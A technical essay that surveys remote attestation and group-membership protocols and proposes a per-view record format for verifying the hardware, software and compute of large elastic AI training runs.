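Cloud providers face a similar problem with services that grow and shrink with demand. *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (Jing, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical program that sends scans to an image-recognition service running in many interchangeable copies. The program can't know in advance which copy will answer, and the copies' measurements may differ in harmless details such as memory size. The paper proposes "scale-out attestation", which gives all copies of a service one shared identity.

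1. The system's operator starts an infrastructure agent, a program that holds a policy on acceptable hardware and system software. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is supposed to be unable to read or alter.
2. A deployment agent starts on each new machine and sends the infrastructure agent an attestation report. If the report satisfies the policy, the deployment agent receives a secret key that all approved machines share.
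3. A customer attests the infrastructure agent, obtains the matching public key and uses it to encrypt a deployment request. The request describes the program to run and its settings.
4. An untrusted scheduler chooses a machine. The deployment agent there decrypts the request, verifies the program and hashes selected parts of the request. This hash is the shared identity.
5. When one program connects to another, it compares the other's identity with the value it expects.

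The customer performs one attestation, and the provider can then add or remove machines without affecting it. For a training run, such a certificate would remain valid through all 80 failures a day, because a standby that satisfied the policy could join.

It also could not distinguish a run with 16 replicas from one with 17. Jing and colleagues intend the replicas to be indistinguishable, since a client of a cloud service has no reason to count them, but a regulator has a reason to count them if it wants to know how much computing went into a model.

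Jing and colleagues leave the scheduler untrusted, which lets cloud providers change it freely. They criticise two earlier systems, Constellation for trusting a cluster's scheduler and MarbleRun for trusting a central coordinator. In a training run, however, the scheduler or coordinator tracks which machines are in the job, so a design that leaves it untrusted gives up the most direct source of a roster.

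The identity covers configuration files and chosen environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts). It excludes command-line arguments because reordering them would change the hash. Training programs often take important settings on the command line, so an operator could change those settings without changing the identity, unless the approved program read them only from files.

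The threat model is a more serious obstacle. Jing and colleagues assume that the cloud provider may be malicious, but they exclude physical tampering. A treaty verifier must account for tampering because the inspected party owns the building. Since approved machines share one secret key, extracting it from one machine would probably let unapproved machines pose as approved.

The evidence so far comes from a small prototype that Jing and colleagues ran on two servers. They list the servers' processors, memory and network cards, but no GPUs. Attestation added less than 3% to the 18 milliseconds it took to start a program. Opening a connection took 63 to 141 microseconds instead of 45 to 55. They had finished the deployment agent and the operating system changes, but apparently not the infrastructure agent, which applies the policy.

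A rule can include a numerical limit, such as the adjustable cap O'Gara and colleagues describe. Under this cap, chips authenticate one another before exchanging data, and only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can raise the limit on connections. A cap still works when chips are replaced because it doesn't depend on which chips are connected. But a limit on each chip's own connections may not limit the size of the cluster. In Meta's gradient exchange, GPUs from different replicas form a ring, and each one communicates only with its two neighbours, whether the ring has 12 members or 120.

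### Views or steps

In Meta's system, a failure normally changes the roster twice. All 6,125 GPUs of the replica leave, and about ten minutes later they return, with up to eight replaced. Eighty failures a day therefore produce about 160 views. Some failures involve no replacement. Operating system kernel faults, which caused 5.8% of the interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job, were usually fixed by a reboot. The old roster then returns unchanged, but a new view is still needed because the replica was absent for the steps in between.

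A day has room for 4,320 steps of 20 seconds, so an average view would last 27 steps. (Stalls of three minutes per failure take up four hours a day and leave about 3,600 steps.) Listing the participants of every step would mostly repeat the previous list.

A list for every step can leave out replicas that contribute only zeros while they catch up. A sequence of views would count them as working, but the error is small. Suppose that after every failure the returning replica and 14 of the 15 survivors each sit out one step, which is close to the worst case. Then 1,200 of the 69,120 replica-steps in a day are idle, or 1.7%.

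Recording which replicas contributed to each step would take little storage. One bit per replica is enough, which for 16 replicas comes to less than 9 kilobytes a day. But such a log is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. Fresh attestation at every step would add far more overhead.

The number of views depends on how often the job's membership changes. A small run without failures has one view, which is the same as a fixed roster. In PyTorch's most extreme test, the membership changed about once per step, so there would be roughly as many views as steps. However, a verifier has to check a growing series of records, and one missing record could conceal a change. Besides a list of devices, each record also needs other information, such as a link to the previous record.

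### How many fresh reports a day

A new view doesn't necessarily require a new attestation report from every GPU in it. The number of reports depends mainly on who has to attest again:

| Who attests again | Calculation at one failure per 18 minutes | Reports per day | Reports per day at one failure per 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every GPU, at every step | 4,320 × 100,000 | 432 million | 432 million |
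| Every GPU, at every new view | 160 × 100,000 | 16 million | 5.8 million |
| The rebuilt replica, when it returns | 80 × 6,125 | 490,000 | 176,000 |
| Only the replacement server | 80 × 8 | 640 | 230 |

The calculation assumes that each failure affects one replica and one server, that the replica returns before it fails again, and that no planned resizes or mass evictions occur. The figure for the rebuilt replica depends on how the operator divides the cluster. With the 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each that Meta tested, it would be about 655,000.

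Sixteen million reports a day is 185 per second. The revocation check alone takes several requests to NVIDIA's online service for each report, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system. The verifier could perhaps reuse recent answers for certificates that many GPUs share, but each GPU also has its own certificates.

Much of this work would also be redundant. A new report from a GPU that hasn't rebooted may show only that the GPU still exists and can still sign. That is worth checking occasionally, but probably not 160 times a day.

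Attesting only the replacement server, on the other hand, would check too little. Meta's system reboots every GPU in the failed replica, which gives the operator an opportunity to load different firmware on the other 6,117. A verifier who distrusts the operator would therefore want reports from all 6,125 GPUs. That seems practical because the replica stops training for about ten minutes anyway, and the other replicas can continue while the verifier checks the reports. Spread over ten minutes, 6,125 reports come to about ten per second, though the actual rate would be higher because a GPU can't report until it has rebooted.

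### Which claims need a roster

An admission policy is enough for claims that apply equally to every participating machine, provided that no machine can join without satisfying the policy. Such claims hold whether there were 90,000 machines or 100,000. A roster is needed when a claim depends on how many machines worked, which ones, or when. The table applies this distinction to some claims an operator might make, including three that Ansari gives as examples: the result of a safety evaluation, the absence of a prohibited dataset and an upper limit on computing.

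| The operator's claim | What the certificate has to name |
|---|---|
| Every machine ran approved firmware and software | An admission policy |
| A particular safety evaluation ran and gave this result | An admission policy |
| Training used no prohibited dataset | An admission policy, if the approved software checks the data |
| Training used at most X operations | A pool that no outside machine can join |
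| Training used about X operations | A sequence of views |
| These chips spent these hours on the declared run | A sequence of views |
| This faulty chip had left before step 5,000 | A sequence of views |
| These replicas contributed to step 5,000 | The participants of that step |

With a sequence of views, a verifier can estimate the total computing C by adding up the views:

C ≈ c × Σ |Rₖ| × (bₖ − aₖ + 1).

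Here |Rₖ| is the number of GPUs in view k, the bracketed term is the number of steps in the view, and c is the number of operations one GPU performs per step. In Meta's large test, each GPU performed about 450 trillion operations per second, so c was about 9 × 10¹⁵ for a 20-second step. If the run returns to a checkpoint and repeats some steps, both passes count because both used computing time.

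Ordinary engineering also involves claims about particular chips. Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped to enormous values. They identified the faulty server by tracing the weights' position in the model to the machine that held them. After a few weeks of machine replacements, such tracing requires a record of which machine held which position at the time.

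Compute accounting also depends on timing. In Baker and colleagues' version, each certificate records the GPU-hours its workload used, so the operator must disclose every certificate to account for its total chip time. In the 100,000-GPU example, a pool certificate would credit the run with the time of 5,300 GPUs that were idle or doing other work.

The same overestimate is harmless, however, when the aim is to show that a run stayed below a computing limit. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the speed in Meta's test, 100,000 GPUs would reach that number in about 62 hours, and adding the 1,920 spares would shorten this by about an hour. A strict upper bound would have to use the chips' peak speed, which is higher. An operator whose run was much shorter could therefore prove that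 it stayed below the threshold with a pool certificate and the start and end times, without revealing any view changes. The verifier would still need assurance that no machine outside the pool had contributed.

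## How do existing group attestation protocols handle devices that join and leave?

A sequence of views requires a practical way to attest thousands of devices at once. Researchers working on drones, sensors and other small networked devices have studied this problem since 2015 as collective attestation, or swarm attestation. A verifier checks the whole group in one procedure instead of checking each device separately. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024) compares 40 such protocols.

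These protocols need little special hardware. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) reviews designs including SMART, which keeps the attestation program in read-only memory, stores the secret key securely and lets nothing interrupt the program while it runs. Malware that takes over the rest of the device can't change the measurement or forge a result.

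### Adding up results along a tree

SEDA, the first of these protocols, arranges the devices in a spanning tree. One device is at the top, and every other device has one parent, with which it shares a secret key. In Ahmadi and colleagues' account, an attestation works roughly as follows.

1. The verifier sends a request to the top device, and the request travels down the tree.
2. Each device sends its parent a report on its own software, authenticated with the key they share.
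3. The parent adds up two numbers for the branch below it, namely how many devices took part and how many passed, and sends both numbers upwards.
4. The verifier knows in advance that the swarm has s devices. It checks that both numbers equal s − 1 and that the top device is itself healthy.

In a tree of seven devices, one is at the top, two are below it and four are at the bottom. Each middle device reports that 2 out of 2 passed. The top device sums these counts, adds the two middle devices themselves and reports 6 out of 6, which is correct for s = 7. If every parent has two children, 100,000 devices fit into 17 levels, and the verifier still receives only one short report.

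This result is both too strict and too lax for a cluster whose membership changes. SEDA treats a silent device as unhealthy, so a single crashed server would make all 100,000 GPUs fail attestation, and the verifier would not learn which server was responsible. SEDA also shows how many devices are present but not which ones, so if the operator replaced eight GPUs with eight others that held valid keys, the verifier would receive the same two numbers as before.

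A later protocol, SANA, gives each device its own signing key and produces a result that identifies individual devices. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that untrusted machines can collect and merge the devices' signatures. The method builds on multi-signatures, which merge many signatures on one message, and aggregate signatures, which merge signatures on different messages. Anyone who has the devices' public keys can check the merged signature.

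This suits an outside verifier rather well. The operator's servers could merge the signatures, since merging requires no secrets. They could withhold a device's signature but couldn't forge one. Several treaty members could check the same evidence without sharing a key with the devices or with each other. An attacker who extracts one device's key can impersonate only that device. In another protocol, SIMPLE+, all devices share the same two keys, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that an attacker who opens one device can therefore impersonate the entire swarm.

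Ambrosin and colleagues consider SANA's computing overhead severe for small devices, on which they report that an ordinary signature can take a thousand times as long as a keyed hash. The overhead would be negligible on a server. A more important limitation for elastic training is that SANA, like SEDA, requires all devices to stay connected until the attestation is over.

### Agreement among moving devices

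Drones and vehicles drift in and out of radio range, so a tree of links between them soon breaks. Ambrosin and colleagues designed PADS to work without one. At a time set in advance, every device checks its own software against a stored list of acceptable configurations. It also keeps a table with two bits for each device in the swarm:

- 11 means that the device's status is unknown.
- 10 means that the device is healthy.
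- 00 means that the device is compromised.

At first, a device fills in only its own entry and marks all the others as unknown. It then broadcasts its table at regular intervals to whichever devices are in range. A device that receives a table compares it with its own and keeps the smaller value for each entry. With these codes, that is the same as a bitwise AND:

11 AND 10 = 10, and 10 AND 00 = 00.

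An entry can therefore only move from unknown to healthy to compromised. The order in which messages arrive and the number of times a device receives the same one don't affect the result, so a broken link only delays it. The tables gradually become identical, and the verifier can request a copy from any device.

In a simulation with 8,196 devices moving at random, 95% of the devices knew the status of 95% of the swarm in less than 70 seconds on average. The messages grow with the swarm because each one contains the whole table. For n devices, a message has 2n + 224 bits, which is about 2 kilobytes in the simulation and would be 25 kilobytes for 100,000 GPUs. That is a burden for a radio link that sends at most 127 bytes at a time, but trivial in a data centre.

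PADS allows the links between devices to change, but the number of devices, n, is fixed and each device has a permanent place in the table. Ambrosin and colleagues defer support for devices that join or leave after the initial setup to future work. A replacement GPU would therefore have no entry, and the GPU it replaced would show up as unknown in every later attestation. "Unknown" is fairer than SEDA's verdict of unhealthy, but it doesn't distinguish a machine under repair from one that the operator is hiding.

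The tested version of PADS also relies on one secret key shared by all devices, and its threat model excludes physical attacks. If the operator of a training cluster extracted the key from one GPU, it could broadcast a table that marks absent machines as healthy, and the other devices would spread the claim because "healthy" replaces "unknown". According to the paper, separate keys would limit the damage but take more computing time.

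### Measurements on a schedule

All the protocols so far produce a result for one moment. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, have each device build up a history instead. The device measures itself on a schedule, without waiting for a request, and at time t it stores the record

Mₜ = ⟨t, H(memₜ), MAC_K(t, H(memₜ))⟩.

H(memₜ) is a hash of the device's memory at that time. The last part is a message authentication code, a short value that only a holder of the secret key K can compute. The verifier also has K and can collect the records at any time.

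The device can keep these records in unprotected memory. Malware could delete or alter them, but it couldn't produce valid replacements without the key, so the verifier would notice at the next collection. The clock does need protection, because otherwise malware could let the device take an incriminating measurement, then delete that measurement, turn back the clock and leave the device. The device would then take a clean measurement for the same time.

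How useful the history is depends on the time between measurements, T_M, and the time between collections, T_C. The device stores a limited number of records and overwrites the oldest, so the verifier must collect them before the space runs out. Each collection retrieves T_C / T_M records. With a measurement every ten minutes and one collection a day, that is 144 records per device, or 14.4 million for 100,000 GPUs. At about 100 bytes per record, the total is 1.4 gigabytes.

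That is nearly as many as the 16 million reports a day needed to re-attest every GPU at every new view. But the GPUs would not have to answer live requests, and the verifier could check the records overnight. The storage needs no protection, so the operator could keep the records on its own disks.

An operator that knew the schedule could load different firmware right after one measurement and restore the approved version before the next. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest measuring at irregular intervals. If a GPU measures itself about once an hour at times the operator can't predict, a ten-minute substitution has roughly a one-in-six chance of coinciding with a measurement. If the operator made 30 such substitutions, the chance of at least one detection would be above 99%.

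ERASMUS doesn't define a group, so machines can easily join and leave. Each device has its own history, which isn't affected when other devices leave. For the same reason, the history doesn't show which training job a GPU worked on, or whether it worked at all. A gap in the history could also mean either that the machine was switched off for repair or that its operator erased the records. Reboots after failures would make short gaps routine, so the verifier would need to know when each machine was meant to be off.

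The shared key is also a problem because a verifier that holds it could fabricate records. Rival states would be unlikely to accept each other's inspectors having that ability. Carpent and colleagues say that public-key signatures would also work, though each measurement would take more computation.

### Change during an attestation and between attestations

Ahmadi and colleagues grade the protocols by "dynamicity", which sounds like the property an elastic cluster needs. They define it, however, as the amount of change that a protocol tolerates while one attestation is taking place. Changes between one attestation and the next don't count. There are four grades:

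- **Static:** the connections between devices stay the same throughout the attestation.
- **Quasi-static:** connections may change as long as no message is affected. For example, a link may drop after one message and return before the next.
- **Dynamic:** devices may move gradually and acquire new neighbours, but every device remains reachable.
- **Highly dynamic:** connections may change unpredictably, and devices may drop out, return and reappear elsewhere.

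The comparison has 41 entries because one protocol appears in two versions. Thirteen are graded highly dynamic, 4 dynamic, 3 quasi-static and 12 static, and 8 have no grade. The remaining entry, FADIA, is labeled "Static + join/leave", the only label that mentions joining and leaving separately.

| Protocol | Grade | Can the set of devices change? | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Static | Only between attestations, and the verifier needs the new total | One verdict for the whole swarm |
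| SANA | Static | Only between attestations | A result that identifies individual devices |
| PADS | Highly dynamic | No, only the links can change | A status for each device, including "unknown" |
| ERASMUS, with a tree protocol to relay the records | Highly dynamic | Yes, because each device keeps its own history | A series of measurements from each device |
| FADIA | Static + join/leave | Yes, though the connections stay fixed during an attestation | One verdict for all devices, for each subgroup or for each device |

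The grade therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a protocol could follow a training run. PADS has the highest grade but a fixed list of devices, while FADIA has nearly the lowest but can admit new ones. A highly dynamic protocol may also provide only a single snapshot, with no history. Suppose a verifier attests a 100,000-GPU cluster at noon and again at one o'clock. At Meta's estimated failure rate, about three replicas would drop out and return in between. The verifier could find some new devices by comparing the two snapshots, but it couldn't tell when they arrived or which steps they missed.

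Even within a single snapshot, the results for different devices may refer to different times. Ahmadi and colleagues call a result asynchronous if each device was healthy at some time during the attestation, and synchronous if all of them were healthy at the same time. Malware that can move between devices could stay ahead of asynchronous measurements, so that every device would pass. A cluster's operator could similarly load the approved firmware on each group of machines shortly before it is measured. Almost all the protocols aim only for asynchronous results, because synchronous ones require closely synchronised clocks or dedicated hardware.

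Some protocols treat a device's absence as a warning sign because they assume that an attacker has to take a device offline for a while to tamper with it. In SCAPI, one such protocol, devices frequently receive new secrets, and a device that misses an update can no longer take part. This would be a convenient way to enforce evictions from an elastic cluster, because a departed machine could no longer attest as a member. But it would also shut out every GPU in a replica that is being rebuilt. At Meta's estimated failure rate, the verifier would have to readmit about 490,000 GPUs a day, or raise as many false alarms if it treated each absence as tampering.

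Ahmadi and colleagues found that most of these protocols support their security claims with only proof sketches or informal reasoning. They checked one, SIMPLE+, with an automated prover, using a model with two devices and at most two rounds of attestation. SIMPLE+ satisfied the weaker properties, which require a "healthy" verdict to be reliable, but failed the stronger ones, which also require an "unhealthy" verdict to be reliable. The proof for individual devices took 14.1 hours, so checking a large group with changing members seems infeasible with this method.

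### Members that share a secret

Cloud software is closer to a training cluster because its machines work on a common task. An application's owner usually has to attest each new enclave, a program that runs inside a trusted execution environment, before giving it any secrets, so the cloud provider can't add enclaves on its own. *Autonomous Membership Service for Enclave Applications* (2019) addresses this problem. In the simplest solution it describes, a directory server keeps a roster of active enclaves and expels those that appear faulty. A new enclave can start up but can't do any work until the server approves its request to join.

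*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system for machine learning, designed to protect training in clouds that the customer doesn't trust. A collective attestation protocol first verifies all participating enclaves and enforces what the paper calls hardware exclusivity, presumably so that one machine can't pose as several. A node may store or process its share of the training data and the model only after these checks.

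These shares come from secret sharing, a way of splitting a number so that no single holder can read it. Take the secret 7 and the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Node 1 receives f(1) = 10, node 2 receives f(2) = 13 and node 3 receives f(3) = 16. Any two nodes can draw the line through their points and read off the secret at x = 0, but one point alone fits infinitely many lines. (Real systems calculate with remainders modulo a prime number, so that a share gives nothing away.)

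When the membership changes, SENTRA reshares the secret. In the example, the nodes could switch to the line 7 + 5x, which has the same secret, so node 2 would hold 17 and node 3 would hold 22. If node 1 has left, its old share of 10 is useless, because combining it with node 2's new share gives the line 3 + 7x and the wrong secret, 3. SENTRA uses dynamic proactive secret sharing, in which the nodes make this switch without ever reconstructing the secret.

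Resharing leaves a former member unable to contribute, whereas a roster only records that the machine should have stopped. Resharing also limits how far the group can shrink, because a computation that involves multiplication may need more nodes than recovering the secret does. For example, if each secret is encoded as a line, two points are enough to recover it, but multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

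Zarezadeh and colleagues report that their prototype recovers from node failures in about 8 seconds and that running it in hardware enclaves adds 8.3% overhead. It processes up to 8.89 training examples per second. These results are encouraging for small confidential jobs but are weak evidence about a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, where rebooting and reconnecting take up most of the recovery time.

For an outside verifier, speed matters less than whether a change of membership triggers a new attestation and leaves a record that an outsider can check. The rule that no node may hold shares before attestation implies that a newcomer must attest too. In their abstract, Zarezadeh and colleagues don't mention whether existing members attest again or whether the system keeps any lasting evidence of the change. SENTRA does store its data under version numbers, which protects against a cloud provider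 restoring an old state. These numbers could help to date a change, but they don't by themselves identify the members.

Resharing can be combined with a public record of applications to join. In *0023 keymanager secret sharing*, a design document from the blockchain project Oasis, enclaves that manage keys apply to join each new group of share-holders through the network's consensus layer, which maintains its common ledger. The group manages keys and does no training, but many parties can read its applications, and nobody has to trust a single operator to report them.

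### What a GPU cluster could borrow

Aggregation carries over most directly. Meta's replicas already have leaders, so reports could be merged in a two-level tree. Each leader would collect the reports of the 6,125 GPUs in its replica, and the verifier would receive 16 merged results. Ahmadi and colleagues call a result with one verdict per subgroup "intermediate". A crash would then invalidate the verdict on one replica but not those on the other 15. With signatures like SANA's, the verifier wouldn't have to trust the leaders, but the GPUs' attestation keys would have to support merging signatures, which ordinary signature schemes don't.

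Self-measurement would need more adaptation. A small device can hash its entire memory, but a GPU's memory holds weights that change at every step, so a hash of all of it would never match a reference value. The measurement would have to cover only the firmware and the program.

Timing also matters more, because all the GPUs wait for the slowest. A PADS self-check takes 187 milliseconds on a small device. If every GPU had to stop for that long every ten minutes, and each chose its own moment, some would be pausing during every 20-second step, and training would slow down by about 1% or more. Pausing them all together between two steps would reduce the loss to about 0.03%. It would also check every machine at the same time, so an operator couldn't pass by moving approved firmware from one group of machines to the next. PADS coordinates its devices this way using a secret number, from which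 each device calculates the same unpredictable sequence of times. The operator must not learn that number, which is harder to guarantee when the operator owns the machines.

Much of the rest of the design of swarm protocols addresses problems that data centres don't have. Data centre machines don't move out of range or run on batteries, and a coordinator or consensus service already tracks which ones are present. That service could supply the membership list directly, so the machines wouldn't need to broadcast tables until they all agree, but the verifier would then have to trust the service.

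Swarm protocols don't record which devices work together. Whether a drone is compromised doesn't depend on what its neighbours are doing, so a protocol can attest it without checking whether they cooperate. Ahmadi and colleagues know of no protocol that reports even how the devices are connected. For a training run, the verifier needs to know which devices exchanged gradients and during which steps. A swarm protocol's timestamp could show that a GPU was healthy at 12:40, but the verifier would need a separate record to connect that time to step 121 and to the other GPUs that took part in it.

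## What should the record of one view contain?

About half of what the record of a membership view needs comes from two older fields. Designers of distributed systems, in which several computers act as one service, have numbered their membership lists since the 1980s. Designers of encrypted messaging later used cryptography to bind each numbered list to the group's history.

### Numbered views in Isis

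Isis was a system for building services that survive crashes, developed at Cornell University in the 1980s. Birman and Joseph (1987) describe its central idea, the virtually synchronous process group, in *Exploiting Virtual Synchrony in Distributed Systems*. Messages, crashes and recoveries appear to the group's processes (running programs) to happen one at a time and in an agreed order.

Computers normally use a time limit to decide whether another computer has failed, so two of them can get different results for the same machine. Birman's *A History of the Virtual Synchrony Replication Model* gives the example of a process p that classifies q as failed while r classifies both as healthy. Isis resolved such conflicts with a membership service. When p reports that q has failed, the service informs every process connected to q, and they all cut their connections to it, even if q is still running.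 A wrongly expelled process must rejoin as if it had just started.

A training record can likewise list the members that the coordinator or consensus service decided on, without claiming to know which machines were broken. An operator can't honestly certify much more than that, since most of the machines ByteDance evicts on suspicion turn out to be healthy.

Birman recalls that his group thought of membership as a growing sequence of records, one for each change, which they first called "membership epochs" and later "views". All members see the same contents for a view, including a ranked list of members and the event that triggered the change. Birman wrote in 2009 that such protocols could handle hundreds of thousands of events per second in a single group, so the about 160 view changes a day in a large training run would be a light load.

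Chockler, Keidar and Vitenberg (2001), in *Group Communication Specifications*, compared more than thirty specifications of such systems and wrote out the rules they follow. Several of these rules bear on training:

- **View numbers only go up.** No process can adopt the same view twice, and any two processes that adopt the same two views do so in the same order. A process that crashes and returns under its old name can break this rule if it starts counting again from the beginning. An old message that is still travelling through the network might then pass for a new one. Isis therefore gave a returning process a new incarnation number.
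- **Somebody survives.** In systems that allow only one line of views, at least one member of each view must continue into the next, so that it can pass on what happened. In elastic training, a surviving replica passes on the model.
- **A message belongs to the view in which its sender sent it.** Many systems guarantee this, usually by making members stop sending while the view changes.
- **Members that continue together have received the same messages.** This is the virtual synchrony property. If two processes move from one view directly to the next, they have the same state, and neither has to copy it from the other.

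Meta's fault-tolerant training system does not follow the last rule. Salpekar and colleagues argue that GPUs must agree within a replica, but that replicas can safely disagree for a while because one that has fallen behind can copy the model from another. Two replicas that survive a crash may therefore enter the next view with different models. A list of survivors doesn't show which of them had to copy the model, so a training record also needs to show how far each replica had got.

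Chockler and colleagues assume that no process behaves maliciously, as does most of the work they survey. An outside verifier can't assume that about an operator, so a training record also needs protection against later changes.

### Numbered states in encrypted group chats

*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, specifies an internet standard for encrypted chats among groups of two to several thousand members. The members largely distrust the server that delivers their messages. MLS divides a group's history into a single sequence of numbered states called epochs.

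1. A member proposes to add somebody, remove somebody or replace its own keys.
2. A member sends a commit, a signed message that puts one or more proposals into effect. The commit also supplies fresh random data, encrypted so that a removed member can't read it.
3. Every member updates its copy of a tree that has one leaf for each member, and computes the root hash.
4. Every member adds the commit to a running hash of all commits so far.
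5. Every member derives a new group secret from the previous state's secret, the fresh random data and a summary of the group. The summary contains the group's identifier, the number of the new state, the root hash and the running hash.

In simplified form, the running hash after commit n is

Tₙ = hash(Tₙ₋₁ ‖ commitₙ),

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. This is a hash chain. (The standard uses two hashes per state. The second one adds a short code that a sender can compute only with the new secret.)

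Because the summary is used to compute the secret, members who disagree about the group's history or current membership get different secrets and can't read each other's messages. A removed member lacks the fresh random data, so it can't read the group's new messages.

A training cluster, too, could have its replicas encrypt their gradients with a key derived from the view record. A machine without the key could not take part in the exchange, and replicas with conflicting records could not train together. Meta's system already sets up new connections between replicas after a failure, so it could change keys at the same time. However, the keys would have to stay inside hardware that the operator can't read, or the operator could give them to any machine. Even then, a listed server could pass on the work of unlisted ones. Encryption would presumably also slow down the gradient exchange, and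 someone would have to measure by how much.

The MLS group summary has no dedicated fields for attestation evidence, software versions, model state or the time, but it allows extensions.

### A record for a training run

No published training system appears to keep a record with all the fields listed below. The format is a new design that combines known parts. The identifier, number, hash chain and membership tree follow MLS, and the stated reason for each change follows Isis. Elastic training systems already track most of the step and role information, and attestation supplies the evidence and software measurements.

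Nobody can know at the start of a view how long it will last, so each record has two halves. The opening half contains facts that hold for the whole new view, and the closing half contains what happened in the previous one. For example, record 2 opens view 2 and closes view 1. When the run ends, a last record closes the final view without opening another.

| Field | What it contains | False claim it blocks |
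|---|---|---|
| **Opening half** | | |
| Run identifier | A random number chosen at the start of the run | A record from another run belongs to this one |
| View number | The previous number plus one | No record is missing between these two |
| Previous hash | The hash of the whole previous record | The earlier records have always looked like this |
| Roster root | The Merkle root of all servers, and how many there are | This server was in the job (or this extra one was not) |
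| Changes and reasons | What joined, left or changed, and the operator's stated reason | The operator gave a different reason at the time |
| First step | The first training step of the new view | This server joined later than it did |
| Parallel layout | The hash of a file that gives each GPU's position and its part of the model | This faulty GPU never held that layer |
| State digest | The hash of the model, optimizer state and data positions at the start of the view | The run continued from its own model, when the operator had loaded another |
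| Evidence root | The Merkle root of the attestation evidence for every server | Every server had attested before it joined |
| Software measurements | The hashes of the firmware, driver, training program and settings | The program was the same throughout |
| Opening time | When the view began | The view lasted longer or shorter than it did |
| **Closing half** | | |
| Last committed step | The last step that each replica applied to its model | All replicas had the same model when the view ended |
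| Roles | The steps in which each replica trained or caught up | This replica did useful work in every step |

A field in the record prevents a false claim only if the signer is honest or someone can check the field against other evidence. An operator that controls every signature could write a false record from the start.

The stated reason for a departure is the hardest field to verify, because no signature can show why a machine left. But the operator must choose a reason when the machine leaves, and a verifier can compare the totals for each reason with normal failure rates. On Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues sorted 678 interruptions by cause. Faulty GPU memory was the most common at 22.9%, and only 1% had no known cause. If another operator reported a third of its departures as unexplained, a verifier would have reason to ask where the machines went.

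A reason is often available quickly. Meta's diagnostic tool takes less than five seconds per analysis and identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused deliberately. Numerical errors are harder to diagnose, and some investigations took days. An operator should therefore be able to enter "suspected" as a reason and correct it in a later record, leaving the original entry in place.

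The digest of the model state should take only a few seconds to compute, because each GPU's share can be hashed in parallel. Assuming a typical 14 bytes per weight for the weights and optimizer state together, a model with 2 trillion weights has 28 terabytes of state, or about 3.4 gigabytes per GPU in a replica of 8,192 GPUs. At one gigabyte per second, each share would take between three and four seconds to hash, compared with 20 seconds for a training step. When a replica is catching up, the healthy GPUs copy their state to CPU memory anyway, so the CPUs could hash it there. A Merkle tree would then combine the separate hashes into one.

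The healthy replicas' digests should also match. In Meta's ring of replicas, each GPU computes the final sum for one portion of the gradient and passes it around, so all replicas apply the same numbers. If two healthy replicas report different digests, one of them has a hardware fault, a software fault or a different model. Matching digests show only that the replicas hold the same result, not that the training was honest.

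The digest should cover the data positions because they are the only part of the state that differs between replicas. Meta's system already keeps them in a small file, which an operator could hash.

The evidence has a separate tree from the roster because GPUs may produce fresh evidence while the roster stays the same, and a single tree would make this look like a change of membership. The operator can reuse old evidence for servers that haven't rebooted. Each roster entry should also include a random number. Without it, a competitor who obtained the hashes could test a list of likely device identifiers against them.

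### Replicas and the servers inside them

The roster should list each replica and, under it, that replica's servers. Committed steps, roles and model state belong to replicas, while identities and evidence belong to servers and their chips.

Existing systems already work on both levels. According to PyTorch's documentation, each replica in torchft has a manager that collects reports from its workers, while the Lighthouse deals only with replicas. An operator could therefore fill the upper level of the roster from the Lighthouse but would have to collect the lower level from the managers or the servers themselves.

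To build the roster root, the operator first makes a Merkle tree for each replica. Each entry lists the identities of one server's main processor and eight GPUs. The operator then builds a second, much smaller tree, in which each entry contains a replica's name and the root of its tree. Standby servers form a separate group, which a verifier would leave out when totaling the compute.

In a cluster of 12 replicas with 1,024 servers each, a proof that one server belongs to the roster needs 10 hashes inside the replica and 4 above it. A single tree of all 12,288 servers would also need 14, so the second level doesn't make proofs longer. Replacing a server in one replica leaves the roots of the other 11 the same, so a verifier can see immediately that nothing in them has changed. The second level also lets the operator reveal how many replicas there are without identifying any server.

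Two levels would also help with group keys. Barnes and colleagues designed MLS for groups of up to thousands of members. A group of 100,000 GPUs would far exceed that, but a group that counted each replica as one member would have only 10 to 20.

The main difficulty is that not every system treats a replica as a unit. In ElasWave, a replica that loses a server stays in the run. A record could keep the replica on the upper level and remove only that server from the lower level. The layout file would then have to show what each GPU does, because a GPU's replica would no longer determine its work. In Google's system, the upper level would list slices.

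Replica names need an incarnation number like the one Isis used. If the record called a replica A.1 before a crash and A.2 afterwards, nobody could mistake evidence about the old machines for evidence about the new ones.

### Which changes open a new view?

A new view should begin whenever a fact in the opening half stops being true. This includes any change to the servers in a replica, and also a software update, even if every server stays in place.

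An update makes the software measurements in the current record false for all later steps. MLS provides a precedent for opening a new numbered state without anyone joining or leaving, because a member can do so by replacing its keys.

The extra records would add little overhead. ByteDance's 32 code changes in three months would open fewer views than Meta's system would open in a day at its estimated failure rate. Each update would require fresh evidence from every machine that loaded the new code. ByteDance's 9,600 GPUs would therefore produce about 307,000 GPU reports over the three months, fewer than Meta's returning replicas would generate in a day. If an update reaches the replicas one after another, each stage opens its own view, and the record has to list each replica's software separately.

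A change of layout should also open a new view, since systems such as COPUS can rearrange the model while the roster and the program stay the same. In this case, the GPUs don't need to attest again unless they reboot or load different software.

By contrast, a replica that moves from catching up to training should not open a new view. Its devices and software are the same as before, so there is nothing new to attest. The operator also can't always say in advance when the change will happen, because a slow copy can delay it by a step. If it did open a new view, each failure would produce about four views instead of two, because a catch-up ends once after the crash and again after the replica returns. At 80 failures a day, there would be about 320 views instead of 160.

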